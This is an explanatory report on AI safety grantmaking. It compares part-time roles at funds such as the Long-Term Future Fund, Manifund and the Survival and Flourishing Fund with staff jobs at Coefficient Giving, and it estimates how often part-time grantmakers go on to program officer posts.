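# From Part-Time Grantmaking to Program Officer Jobs in AI Safety

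## The part-time and full-time jobs in AI safety grantmaking

AI safety grantmaking is the work of choosing which people and projects should get philanthropic money to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the money comes from a small number of very wealthy donors. It pays for research groups, policy institutes, training programs and individuals trying out a first project. The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Some grantmakers are program staff, salaried employees of a funder who investigate and recommend grants. Others are part-time grantmakers, who keep another main job, often in AI safety itself, and spend a few hours a week or a few weeks a year on grants. Whether part-time work leads to a staff job matters to people offered part-time roles and to funders who want to hire.

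Funders want to hire. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimated in March that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years there, spent 20 minutes on the estimate and calls it low-confidence. Including program leaders, advisers and people in related jobs raises it to perhaps 70 to 90. Part-time grantmakers are counted by their hours, so eight people working five hours a week count as one full-time equivalent. Hazell expects the field to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, and $1 billion divided among 30 to 60 full-time equivalents is between $17 million and $33 million each.

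Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, made the same complaint in May. His *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) claims that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. One reader compared some 50 grantmakers with roughly 1,400 people working on AI safety, or 28 per grantmaker, and saw no shortage. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the ratio leaves out everyone who would enter the field if somebody funded them. The same hiring round drew more than 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email another reader posted. Muehlhauser's explanation is that the funder has a high bar, that managers' time is scarce too, and that rounds often end with too few people above the bar "as far we can assess" in the time available. If he is right, the funder has plenty of applicants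 but too few it can recognise as good, and a record of part-time grants might help with that.

### Three part-time roles

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) ran on part-time fund managers from 2017 to August 2026. It was a pool of donations within EA Funds, a grantmaking project of the effective altruism movement, and mostly made small grants. A manager typically worked 3 to 10 hours a week. When Asya Bergal joined in June 2020, the fund had five managers and received about 50 applications in each of its three yearly rounds, as Bergal recalls in *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*. By 2022 it was distributing $12 million a year to more than 250 projects. One manager investigated an application, wrote notes and proposed a score, and the others read the notes and voted, according to *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (2023), an advertisement for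 a chair who would make the final decisions. In the same advertisement, the fund acknowledged that having only part-time staff made planning hard and slowed its decisions. Half of applicants waited more than 28 days for an answer, some far longer.

A sister fund gives some idea of the pay. In the notice *AWF is looking for full-time or part-time fund managers*, EA Funds offered part-time managers of its Animal Welfare Fund $60 an hour for at least six hours a week.

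A regrantor has more freedom but less money. Manifund, an online funding platform, gives each regrantor a budget of $100,000 or more and looks for people who can spend at least five hours a month on it. Typical grants run from $5,000 to $50,000. The regrantor decides alone, without a committee, and Manifund can get the money to the recipient within a week. The first ten regrantors for 2025 included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They also included Aidan O'Gara, who already made grants for a living at Longview Philanthropy, so one person can hold both jobs at once. Manifund pitches the scheme to donors as a part-time program officer as a service.

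The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises a few donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and takes on recommenders for one funding round at a time. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, a former recommender described the work as a month or two of investigation that ends with millions of dollars in grants. Lightspeed Grants, a separate program that used the same method, paid its five evaluators $20,000 each.

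That method is the S-process, short for "simulation process". For each application, recommenders specify a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. Suppose a recommender thinks project A's first $100,000 would do more good than anything else in the pool, but the next dollar would do less than project B's first. The recommender's money then goes to A up to $100,000 and after that to B. An algorithm makes these allocations for each recommender in turn, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained when describing an earlier round. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, which set how far to defer to each one. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves during the round, and the donor can adjust the amounts at the end.

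Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, and the round produced $34.33 million in recommendations, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The fund had forecast $2 million to $4 million each for its freedom and fairness tracks, but the three recommenders on the freedom track accounted for $13.99 million and the three on the fairness track for $1.8 million. Tallinn, the donor, had the final say throughout, so a large total beside a recommender's name reflects his trust as well as the recommender's own ranking.

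### The staff job

Titles at a large funder rise from program associate to associate program officer, program officer and senior program officer, sometimes with others in between. Open Philanthropy advertised two of the lower positions in 2025 in *Program Associate/Senior Program Associate, Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Baseline compensation in the San Francisco Bay Area was about $137,000 for a program associate and $187,000 for a senior program associate. After a year, the funder expected a program associate to be largely responsible for more than $10 million in grants annually, or for other work of equal value. The figure for a senior program associate was $25 million.

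Expectations have since gone up. Muehlhauser tells applicants in 2026 that a new grantmaker would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving expects to give about $1 billion to AI work in 2026 from its main donor, Good Ventures, not counting money from the other donors it advises. These are a recruiter's forecasts, and the 2025 advertisement was for a different team, so the two sets of numbers do not show a clear trend. The low end of Muehlhauser's range is close to the total the LTFF gave away in nine years.

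That comparison exaggerates the difference between the two jobs. The LTFF's average grant was about $43,000, whereas a staff member may renew an established organisation's funding for millions in a single decision, so dollars moved are a poor measure of how many hard judgements somebody has made. Staff members also don't move money alone. Hazell describes investigating a proposal and then writing a recommendation that senior colleagues can support. Part of the job is explaining why a grant should be made to people who have no time to study it themselves, such as a chief executive. A Manifund regrantor with $100,000 has more personal authority over that sum than a program associate has over $10 million.

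Staff also do a lot of work besides making grants. Hazell guesses that a third of the job went to advising grantees, writing strategy memos, hiring, making introductions and dealing with other funders. Someone working five hours a week has little time for any of this.

### Passive and active grantmaking

Passive grantmaking means judging the proposals that applicants send. Besides accepting or rejecting a proposal, a grantmaker can ask for a different budget, tie the second half of a grant to milestones, or urge the applicant to be more ambitious. In active grantmaking, the funder works out what ought to exist, then finds or persuades people to build it. Hazell's examples include writing the plan for a new organisation and pitching it to possible founders, and designing a funding program from scratch. A recent example of such a program is Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative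 AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026. Astralis and Macroscopic Ventures set aside about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe.

This distinction is Muehlhauser's main reason for treating part-time and staff work as different jobs. The former SFF recommender had argued that if people hired for a month or two can move millions of dollars well, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same and has no need to plead for staff. If they can't, the recommender argued, the SFF is doing harm and should stop. Muehlhauser replied that nearly all SFF grants, as far as Muehlhauser knew, respond to applications, while most of the new staff time on the governance team would probably go to strategy and active grantmaking, which take far more time and context. Coefficient Giving had closed a standing call for proposals to free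 people for that work.

This is a fair explanation of where the extra hours go, but it leaves more doubt about whether recommenders do the passive work well. Muehlhauser suspected that grantmakers with more time would have decided some recent SFF grants differently, though he admitted not knowing many of the recipients.

Whether grantmakers work part-time does not fully determine whether they seek out projects or wait for applications. Manifund wants its regrantors to look for projects and approach people who have not applied. The staff team that replaced the LTFF has deliberately chosen open applications, arguing that many of its best grants will be ones it would never have thought to ask for.

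### The changes of August 2026

In August 2026 the LTFF's managers stepped back and closed the fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Caleb Parikh, who led it, gave the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Other funders had moved into the same area, the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and Parikh doubted that full-time grantmaking lets people develop deep views of the field. There was also friction with the host charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to carry the legal and reputational risk of unusual grants. Parikh had begun to take into account what the charity could handle when deciding which grants to consider.

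About $2.8 million of the remaining balance was to go to existing applicants and other projects under the managers' direction, and about $0.9 million to a successor within EA Funds. Parikh did not want to pass on the old name, because the LTFF's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement.

The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has full-time staff. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis, runs it, and Parikh advises. EA Funds wrote in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) that most grants will be below $150,000, so the fund will serve much the same small, early projects as the LTFF did. It also advertised for a full-time associate program officer who would spend more than 80% of their time on grants. This is a junior staff post for work that people used to do alongside another job.

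Part-time grantmaking continues elsewhere. Some of the former managers still do this work at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where Parikh is managing director, and through Lightcone Commons, a platform that the LTFF manager Oliver Habryka launched in 2026. The platform adapts the S-process so that any number of donors can take part. Evaluators rank projects, donors rank evaluators and projects, and donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Donors keep control of their money and can withdraw before a round closes. The evaluators confirmed for the first round included Parikh and Habryka, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment.

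In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) asks new evaluators for at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 hours in each quarterly round. That is about three hours a week over the first year, the bottom of the LTFF's range, though Habryka expects many to do much more. Evaluators get 2% of whatever donors give on their advice rather than an hourly wage, so steering $2 million in a round would earn $40,000, and an evaluator whom no donor trusts would earn nothing. Unlike SFF recommenders, they need not attend meetings or look at every application, and they can stay on from round to round, so a part-timer could build a longer record than a single SFF round allows. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and by November Lightcone Commons had announced that its grants were decided.

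The number of part-time and full-time grantmaking jobs the field can support depends heavily on the value of AI companies. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next surge of money depended on AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost some 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Good Ventures' co-founder Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. A commenter on Chen's draft would have put the chance of such a crash above 10%. A part-time grantmaker's day job would offer limited protection if the same donors fund it.

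## Two fund chairs who became Open Philanthropy staff

In the two best-documented moves from part-time grantmaking to a staff job, Open Philanthropy hired people who were already chairing funds at EA Funds. Asya Bergal chaired the LTFF, and Max Daniel chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build up the effective altruism community. Both kept their fund roles alongside their new jobs until EA Funds and Open Philanthropy became more separate in 2023.

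### Asya Bergal

Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, when she joined the LTFF in June 2020. She became chair in February 2021 and started at Open Philanthropy that April, according to EA Funds' 2023 update on its relationship with Open Philanthropy.

Bergal had done about ten months of part-time grantmaking before the staff job, only two of them as chair. The fund was small and made 34 grants in all of 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on the first round she chaired, lists 27 grants worth about $1.65 million. Much of the money went to AI safety, including up to $200,000 for David Krueger's new lab at the University of Cambridge and $35,000 for independent research by John Wentworth. The payout date was 2 April, the month she changed jobs, so Open Philanthropy could have looked at how she reasoned about grants, but it was far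 too early to judge the round's results.

Open Philanthropy also knew her work already, because she had spent a fall there as a research analyst before joining the LTFF. It might therefore have hired her even without her fund work. The dates fit that explanation as well as they fit one in which the fund work led to the job.

Her first title was program associate. In August 2026, her Coefficient Giving staff biography, *Asya Bergal*, listed her as an associate program officer for Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.

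### Max Daniel

Daniel had been a part-time grantmaker for twice as long. He joined the EA Infrastructure Fund in March 2021, became chair in the middle of that year, and started at Open Philanthropy in November 2022, after 20 months on the fund and well over a year as chair. He also had to decide what the fund was for. In August 2022, for example, he announced that it would stop funding most university groups. An employer could learn something from that kind of decision that it could not learn from individual grant evaluations.

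He has also risen further. In December 2024, Open Philanthropy's *Max Daniel* listed him as a senior program associate. Forethought's *Max Daniel* and an older profile of his own suggest that he was then chief of staff, both before and after the funder changed its name. By April 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Max Daniel* listed him as a senior program officer on the Short Timelines Special Projects team.

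Daniel's Infrastructure Fund was not an AI safety fund. His case shows that a part-time grantmaker can become program staff at the field's largest funder, but it is little evidence of whether part-time AI safety grantmaking leads to such jobs. Like Bergal, he also had other credentials. He had managed a research training programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and worked as chief of staff to the philosopher William MacAskill on the book *What We Owe the Future*.

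The employer's biographies mention those other jobs but not the funds. When Open Philanthropy introduced Bergal in 2021, *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research (2021)* (Romero, 2021) mentioned AI Impacts and a cryptocurrency hedge fund but not the LTFF, possibly because it listed past jobs and Bergal still held the LTFF post. But Bergal's 2026 biography also leaves out the LTFF, and Daniel's biographies mention the Future of Humanity Institute but not the Infrastructure Fund. A count of such moves based on staff pages would miss both.

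### How much of the staff work concerned AI

Both joined the Longtermist EA Community Growth team, which Claire Zabel led. The team worked to bring more capable people into work on threats to humanity's long-term future, through training programs, events, career grants and support for groups. Open Philanthropy had separate staff for technical AI safety and for AI governance. The community team later became the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team.

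Much of this was AI safety work under another name. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where she writes as abergal, Bergal described spending half her time on AI and half on community-building. Romero's introduction quotes her saying that she enjoyed helping with "foundational thinking around Open Phil's AI grantmaking" and felt some responsibility for the field. She later announced funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI, and a program of that kind continues today as Coefficient Giving's *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*.

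The technical team was also tiny. Bergal wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session that Zhang (2023) opened for the fund, that only one person at Open Philanthropy worked full time on technical AI safety grants. She thought some participants in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, might still get money from Open Philanthropy, though it had no open application for direct AI safety work. Judging by team names alone would therefore understate how much AI safety work a community-growth grantmaker did.

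In his best-known piece of staff work, which had little to do with AI, Daniel evaluated Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that the charity Effective Ventures had bought as a conference venue with Open Philanthropy's money. He compared the running costs with the value of past events, looked at the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and estimated what the capital tied up in the building could earn elsewhere. He recommended ending the funding and selling the house. He wrote that the venue would have comfortably cleared the bar Open Philanthropy used before November 2022 but did not clear the new one.

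Daniel now works on AI, as part of the Short Timelines team. Zabel started the team in 2025, alongside the teams organised by theme, to work out what the funder should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, as Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explains. But Daniel joined it after about three years on staff, when his staff record was presumably a better guide to his abilities than his part-time grants. Of the two, only Bergal went straight from funding AI safety part-time to a staff job with a large share of AI work.

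### Holding both jobs at once

Daniel held both posts for about nine months. Bergal had held both for more than two years, most of her time at the LTFF, when the separation was announced. The funds paid neither of them during that period, because EA Funds staff who were also Open Philanthropy employees did their fund work as volunteers.

The arrangement gave Open Philanthropy an easy source of information. The organisation as a whole had limited visibility into EA Funds, but Daniel and Bergal could see a great deal of it, and Bergal found that the LTFF's open applications helped her understand what there was to fund.

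In return, the LTFF got less access to a much richer funder than it might have expected. One of its team wrote in the 2023 question session that having a chair at Open Philanthropy had "helped less than one might naively think". Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating every good application that the LTFF could not afford to fund. The two funders were working on a way to share applications that would let Open Philanthropy look at them without obliging it to.

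A questioner in the same session argued that since Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy, it must know about the LTFF's best unfunded projects, and asked why it had not paid for them. Bergal answered that a project's lack of Open Philanthropy money was weak evidence against it, because only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants also seemed to apply to Open Philanthropy's programs, and she and several colleagues there were extremely short of time. Her explanation is plausible, but she gave it while the LTFF was asking the public for donations.

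The heaviest demand was on Bergal's attention. Between 2020 and the year to March 2023, applications to the LTFF rose from 211 to 878 and grants from 34 to 263. When she joined, the chair was an ordinary fund manager who also assigned applications. She recalls in *reflections on my time on the long term future fund* that by the time she left, she was "half-heartedly managing a small team" whose members rarely talked to each other. She assigned the work, tracked deadlines and gave a second opinion on applications that only one manager had read. Newer managers needed more of her time per application, and managers kept leaving. Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame for the fund's slow replies.

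A colleague thought some of the fund's problems arose because Bergal was unsure whether an hour on the LTFF did more good than an hour at her day job. This puzzled the colleague, who thought that, given the relative sizes of the two organisations, her fifth hour of the week at the LTFF should be worth more than her fortieth at Open Philanthropy. But the colleague admitted that they did not know what Bergal was responsible for at Open Philanthropy.

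Some rough numbers from the question session support the colleague's view. One LTFF manager guessed that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people, while Open Philanthropy's community team made 350 to 450 with seven or eight. The LTFF therefore made around three times as many grants per person. But another manager put Open Philanthropy's average grant at 10 to 20 times the LTFF's, so a mistake there could cost much more. Bergal's uncertainty looks reasonable given these figures. It was still bad for the fund, because colleagues find it hard to plan around a chair who doubts each week which job matters more.

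The LTFF also lost some independence from Open Philanthropy. Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, wrote in reply to Bergal's reflections that managers short of time were more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's view of an applicant. Several managers told Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, that the fund should give Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than he or the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated EA Funds thought necessary. Sharing a chair can't have been the only reason for this deference, since Open Philanthropy was also a major donor. But an applicant who wanted a second opinion had some reason to doubt that the LTFF's would be independent of Open Philanthropy's.

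### The separation of August 2023

In August 2023, EA Funds announced that Daniel would step down as chair on 2 August and Bergal in October. EA Funds was "unlikely" to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy in future, although Parikh added that this was not a strong commitment. Zabel supervised both chairs at Open Philanthropy and also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds. Parikh would stop meeting regularly with Zabel and meet another board member instead.

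The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 had made all this more urgent. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had also given large sums to the same kinds of project, and its closure left many small groups with few funders besides Open Philanthropy. Parikh wanted a funder that was visibly separate from Open Philanthropy. Applicants would then depend less on one organisation's judgement and feel freer to disagree with it, and EA Funds could back things that Open Philanthropy thought unpromising. Separation would also protect each funder from the other's mistakes. Open Philanthropy did not have to be pushed out, because its staff had made the first approach.

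The awkward part was that over the previous year Open Philanthropy had covered EA Funds' whole operating budget and a substantial share of the two funds' grant budgets, even though most of the LTFF's money came from elsewhere. Open Philanthropy now replaced its fixed grants with a six-month match, giving $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each fund.

Parikh expected the LTFF to attract about $120,000 a month in donations, which the match would raise to $360,000. The fund thought it could spend $1 million a month on projects above its bar, so the forecast implied a shortfall of $640,000 a month. Closing it would take another $213,000 a month in donations, since the match added two dollars for each dollar donated.

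Zabel explained that the match was meant to amplify the judgement of donors outside Open Philanthropy and should not be read as a strong endorsement of the funds. The match was capped and excluded the largest funders for the same reason, since replacing one dominant donor with another would have defeated the purpose.

The appeal went better than Parikh had forecast. By 21 December 2023, according to an update from EA Funds, donors had used up the LTFF's $3.5 million in matching funds. At two to one, that implies at least $1.75 million in donations in under five months, more than double the $720,000 Parikh had expected over six months. The LTFF could raise money without an Open Philanthropy employee as chair, but it had much more trouble finding her replacement.

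### The search for a full-time chair

Parikh had warned that both chairs would be hard to replace. Fund managers were difficult to hire, partly because people interested in these causes had few chances to get hands-on grantmaking experience. The LTFF offered one of those chances, and it had just lost its most experienced manager of applications to a funder with the same hiring problem.

In the meantime one fund manager worked on the LTFF nearly full time. In October 2023 the fund advertised for its first full-time chair in *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*. The pay was $120,000 to $240,000, comparable with program staff salaries at Open Philanthropy. The chair would set strategy, raise money, manage the other grantmakers and evaluate grants, and would start with a three-month trial. About 30 candidates would get interviews and paid test tasks. If no good full-time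 candidate appeared, the fund would consider someone for 20 hours a week or more, but only if the LTFF was their main job, which would have ruled out Bergal's arrangement.

The fund was built on part-time grantmakers, but it did not require part-time grantmaking experience for its own full-time post. It asked for people who had led a significant project and had a fairly deep understanding of technical AI alignment or another relevant science, for example from three or more years of research. Substantial grantmaking experience was a "nice-to-have" that would make a hire much less risky, but the fund was tentatively willing to hire an otherwise great candidate without it.

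Bergal wanted the fund to go back to fixed application rounds if it could not hire more full-time staff, especially a chair, within a few months. Fixed rounds had let part-timers plan around a few busy weeks, whereas the rolling applications she had introduced needed steady work all year.

By 21 November the fund had evaluated a first batch of applicants but had not finished hiring. Whether it ever appointed anyone permanently is unconfirmed. A couple of years later, a commenter on *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* guessed from the fund's website that it had not. Parikh was leading the fund when it closed, which is consistent with that guess.

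### From staff job to part-time fund

Nick Beckstead, by contrast, already worked at Open Philanthropy when he ran the LTFF. He joined in 2014 as one of its early employees and became a program officer, managing grants in areas that included machine learning for AI safety, as he recounts in *About Me*. He ran the LTFF alone until 2018, when the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which then managed the funds, handed it to a committee and kept him on as an adviser. He was still advising when Bergal became chair, and he and Zabel both sat on the panel that chose her.

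Beckstead was already a professional grantmaker when he took on the part-time fund, so he is not an example of part-time work leading to a staff job. Lewis Bollard likewise chaired the Animal Welfare Fund while running Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare program. These funds began partly as a side job for people who already made grants for a living.

One of CEA's four reasons for changing to committees was that more people could develop grantmaking experience, "growing the number of people with this skillset available to the community". Bergal joined the LTFF two years later and was on Open Philanthropy's staff within a year of that, so at least one person followed roughly the path CEA had hoped for.

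Helen Toner was on that first LTFF committee and left some time after Bergal joined. CEA's announcement does not give Toner's employer, so it doesn't show whether Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before or while serving on the committee, and it isn't evidence of a move in either direction.

Beckstead later left Open Philanthropy and became chief executive of the Future Fund. Besides its own staff, the Future Fund relied on a large network of regrantors and people who recommended grants. A commenter on Bergal's reflections had heard a rumour that there were 100 to 200 of them. If that is roughly right, Beckstead, a former program officer, created many more part-time grantmaking roles in a short time than the LTFF did in nine years, and nearly all of them ended when FTX collapsed. He later became policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, and then founded the Secure AI Project.

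## How many part-time grantmakers move, and how many staff came that way

How common Bergal's and Daniel's move looks depends on which of two rates we use. The forward rate is the share of part-time grantmakers who later take a program staff job, which is useful to someone offered a place on a fund. The backward rate is the share of program staff who were part-time grantmakers first, and it helps show where funders find their staff.

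The forward and backward rates can differ widely. If 200 people make grants part-time and two of them end up among a funder's 20 program staff, the forward rate is 1% and the backward rate is 10%. AI safety could have a similar gap. If the Future Fund really had 100 to 200 regrantors and recommenders, and hardly any became program staff, including them would lower the forward rate to nearly zero and barely change the backward rate.

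### What LTFF managers did next

The forward count covers the LTFF's managers and guest managers, from the first committee in 2018 to the fund's closure in August 2026. It leaves out Caleb Parikh, whose main job was already at EA Funds. A person counts as having moved if they later took a salaried job investigating and recommending grants.

CEA announced the Long-Term Future Fund's first five managers: Matt Fallshaw, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Adam Gleave and Bergal had joined by December 2020, when the fund held a public question session, and three guest managers followed in March 2021. Most of the later names come from the author lists of two grant reports, *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues) and *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues). That makes 18 people. The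 total is probably higher, because Bergal's *reflections on my time on the long term future fund* mentions a number of guest managers who came and went, without naming them.

| Main job | LTFF managers and guest managers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Program staff at another funder | Asya Bergal (Open Philanthropy) | 1 |
| Staff at EA Funds itself | Linchuan Zhang | 1 |
| Other work after leaving, or up to the closure | Matt Fallshaw (Bellroy and MIRI), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI), Oliver Habryka (LessWrong and Lightcone Commons), Evan Hubinger (Anthropic), Thomas Larsen (AI Futures Project) | 5 |
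| Other work while on the fund, nothing later confirmed | Lawrence Chan (METR), Clara Collier (*Asterisk* magazine), Daniel Eth (independent), Lauro Langosco (University of Cambridge), Eli Lifland (Sage) | 5 |
| Later main job unconfirmed | Ozzie Gooen, Matthew Graves, Rebecca Kagan, Helen Toner, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu | 6 |

One of the 18 definitely made the move, so the forward rate is 6%. Zhang may be a second case. When Bergal announced that she was stepping down, Parikh was EA Funds' only full-time employee. A later EA Funds roster, which lists Bergal as an adviser, gives EA Funds as Zhang's employer too. If he started while holding another job and then joined the fund's staff, the rate is 11%. As far as is known, he did not go on to a larger funder. Forethought, a research organisation, lists him as a visiting scholar who also manages LTFF grants.

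The others whose later work is known mostly ran organisations or did research. Fallshaw, the first chair, left in 2019. In the comments on the announcement by EA Funds (2019), a colleague recalled that Fallshaw's only stated reason was a lack of time. The colleague thought that Bellroy, the company Fallshaw co-founded, and MIRI, an AI safety research institute, needed him more. Gleave was a doctoral student when he joined the fund and is now chief executive of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation he co-founded, according to its staff page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*. Larsen went from the Center for AI Policy to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Kagan left because she was on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed EA Funds, and had too little time after FTX collapsed. The board seat was not a grantmaking job, and her next main job is unconfirmed.

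EA Funds created the guest manager role in 2021 partly as training. It hoped that guests would develop skills useful at "grantmaking organizations such as EA Funds and Open Philanthropy", and it wanted a pool of candidates for its own regular posts. The guests who can be named are Eth, Gooen, Hubinger and Lifland. Hubinger was a regular manager by the time of the fund's December 2021 report, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, and Eth became one later. None of the four is known to have become program staff anywhere. In this very small sample, the role did more to supply the fund with part-time managers than to supply other funders with staff.

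When the LTFF closed, its managers had an obvious chance to go full time at its successor. But EA Funds chose Lowe Lundin, who does not appear on any LTFF roster, to lead the new fund. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers who planned to keep making grants meant to do so part-time.

The 6% is very uncertain. If these 18 people were a random sample of part-time grantmakers, one move would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 27%. The roster also has gaps, and if three of the six people in the last row had taken staff jobs, the rate would be 22%.

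### Manifund regrantors

Manifund named ten regrantors in its 2025 announcement and mentioned two others, Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS. Excluding O'Gara, who was already on Longview's staff, 11 of them could have moved. Manifund's member list doesn't show who is a regrantor, so the count includes only people Manifund called regrantors in the announcement.

None of the 11 had moved to a program officer job by November 2026, judging by their Manifund profiles. Neel Nanda still led a research team at Google DeepMind, and Marius Hobbhahn still ran Apollo Research. Kidd was still at MATS and Hubinger at Anthropic. Joel Becker was at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Lisa Thiergart directed the SL5 Task Force. Gavin Leech listed Arb Research, which he co-founded, and Tamay Besiroglu listed Mechanize. Richard Ngo described himself as an AI safety and governance researcher. Only Lauren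 Mangla had visibly changed employer, leaving the AI safety centre Constellation to become chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project, where Larsen, another regrantor, also worked. The regrantors write their own profiles and may be slow to update them.

A count of zero is unsurprising, because the 2025 regrantors had had less than two years to move and Manifund picks people who are unlikely to. It mostly avoids inviting existing grantmakers, and part of its pitch to donors is that the experts keep their day jobs. People do move up at Manifund at an earlier stage, from grantee to regrantor. Besiroglu, Thiergart and Hobbhahn all received Manifund grants before Manifund gave them budgets of their own.

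Larsen and Hubinger are on both lists, so the LTFF and Manifund lists together contain 27 different people. One of them (4%) became program staff at another funder. Counting Zhang raises the share to 7%. Neither figure covers SFF recommenders, whose short stints are the easiest kind of grantmaking to combine with another job. The share of them who become program staff could be quite different.

### Where Coefficient Giving found its staff

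The backward count covers 24 people who have worked on or overseen Coefficient Giving's AI teams or its capacity-building team. Official biographies describe the earlier jobs of 23 of them, and Jake Mendel has written about his own. The count leaves out a few colleagues because their profiles don't say what they did before. Ajeya Cotra, for example, led the technical AI safety program in 2024, but METR's *Ajeya Cotra* describes no jobs before those at Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* gives only job titles for Eli Rose and Bastian Stern, two program officers on the capacity-building team in 2025.

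Two of the 24, Bergal and Daniel, are known to have been part-time grantmakers first, a backward rate of 8%. The backward rate includes part-time grantmaking of any kind, so Daniel counts here even though he is not in the forward count. If only AI safety grants count, Bergal is the only case and the rate is 4%.

Both of them joined in 2021 or 2022. The only others in the group who joined in those years were the researchers Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Jason Schukraft. None of the 19 people who have joined since the start of 2023 is known to have been a part-time grantmaker. The count leaves out most people who joined in 2021 or 2022 and have since left, so part-timers' share of hires in those years may have been lower than it appears, and the decline less sharp.

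The governance team has often hired people with very little work experience. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser names four people he hired straight out of university or around graduate school, and recalls that they all moved a lot of money in their first 18 months. Coefficient Giving's biographies of Trevor Levin, Julian Hazell, Catherine Brewer and Nick Gabrieli list no part-time grants. Levin had co-founded a group that runs AI safety programs for students in Boston, and Hazell had worked in research and at the charity Giving What We Can. Brewer had helped organise Oxford's AI safety group, and Gabrieli had done research as a Harvard undergraduate. Ed Williams, who joined more recently, came from the British civil service and management consulting.

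The technical team mostly hired researchers. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Jake Mendel (2025) says he was about as much of a "research archetype" as anyone and spent most of his time on theoretical mathematics. When Open Philanthropy offered him the job in 2024, it told him he was the only candidate left. According to their biographies, Matt MacDermott came from the research organisation LawZero and Aidan Ewart from a fellowship at Anthropic. Erin Robertson had founded Arcadia Impact, which runs AI safety training, and grown it to more than 20 employees. The program director, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, was an Oxford economist who first worked on global health at the funder. In late 2025 the team had only three grant investigators, so hiring one LTFF manager would have given it a backward rate of 25% among investigators.

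Ben Goldhaber joined the Short Timelines team, where Daniel works, in April 2026. He had helped start organisations at the Future of Life Foundation and built up a research hub at FAR.AI. Gleave, the former LTFF manager who runs FAR.AI, stayed there. Goldhaber's colleague Rohan Subramani had founded an AI safety research group, and Alex Lawsen had advised people on their careers at 80,000 Hours. Will Henshall had worked at *TIME* and in consulting. Zabel had been a research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell.

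On the capacity-building team, Abbey Chaver had managed products at start-ups, Noah Topper had been a software engineer at Amazon's cloud business, and Liam Alexander had done AI policy research. David Bernard came from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, as did Schukraft, who made AI governance grants before he moved to the partnerships team. The interim director, Ben Esche, had run finance at Effective Ventures. George Rosenfeld, who oversees the capacity-building and technical teams, had been chief of staff at Effective Ventures' British arm.

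Several other backgrounds are at least as common in this group as part-time grantmaking, which two people are known to have done. Four people (Levin, Hazell, Brewer and Bergal) had held fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that trains people for AI policy work. Levin, Robertson and Subramani had founded or co-founded organisations. Two people came from Rethink Priorities and two from Effective Ventures.

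### Part-time work that biographies leave out

The other biographies may have the same gap as Bergal's and Daniel's, so the biographies alone cannot settle the backward rate.

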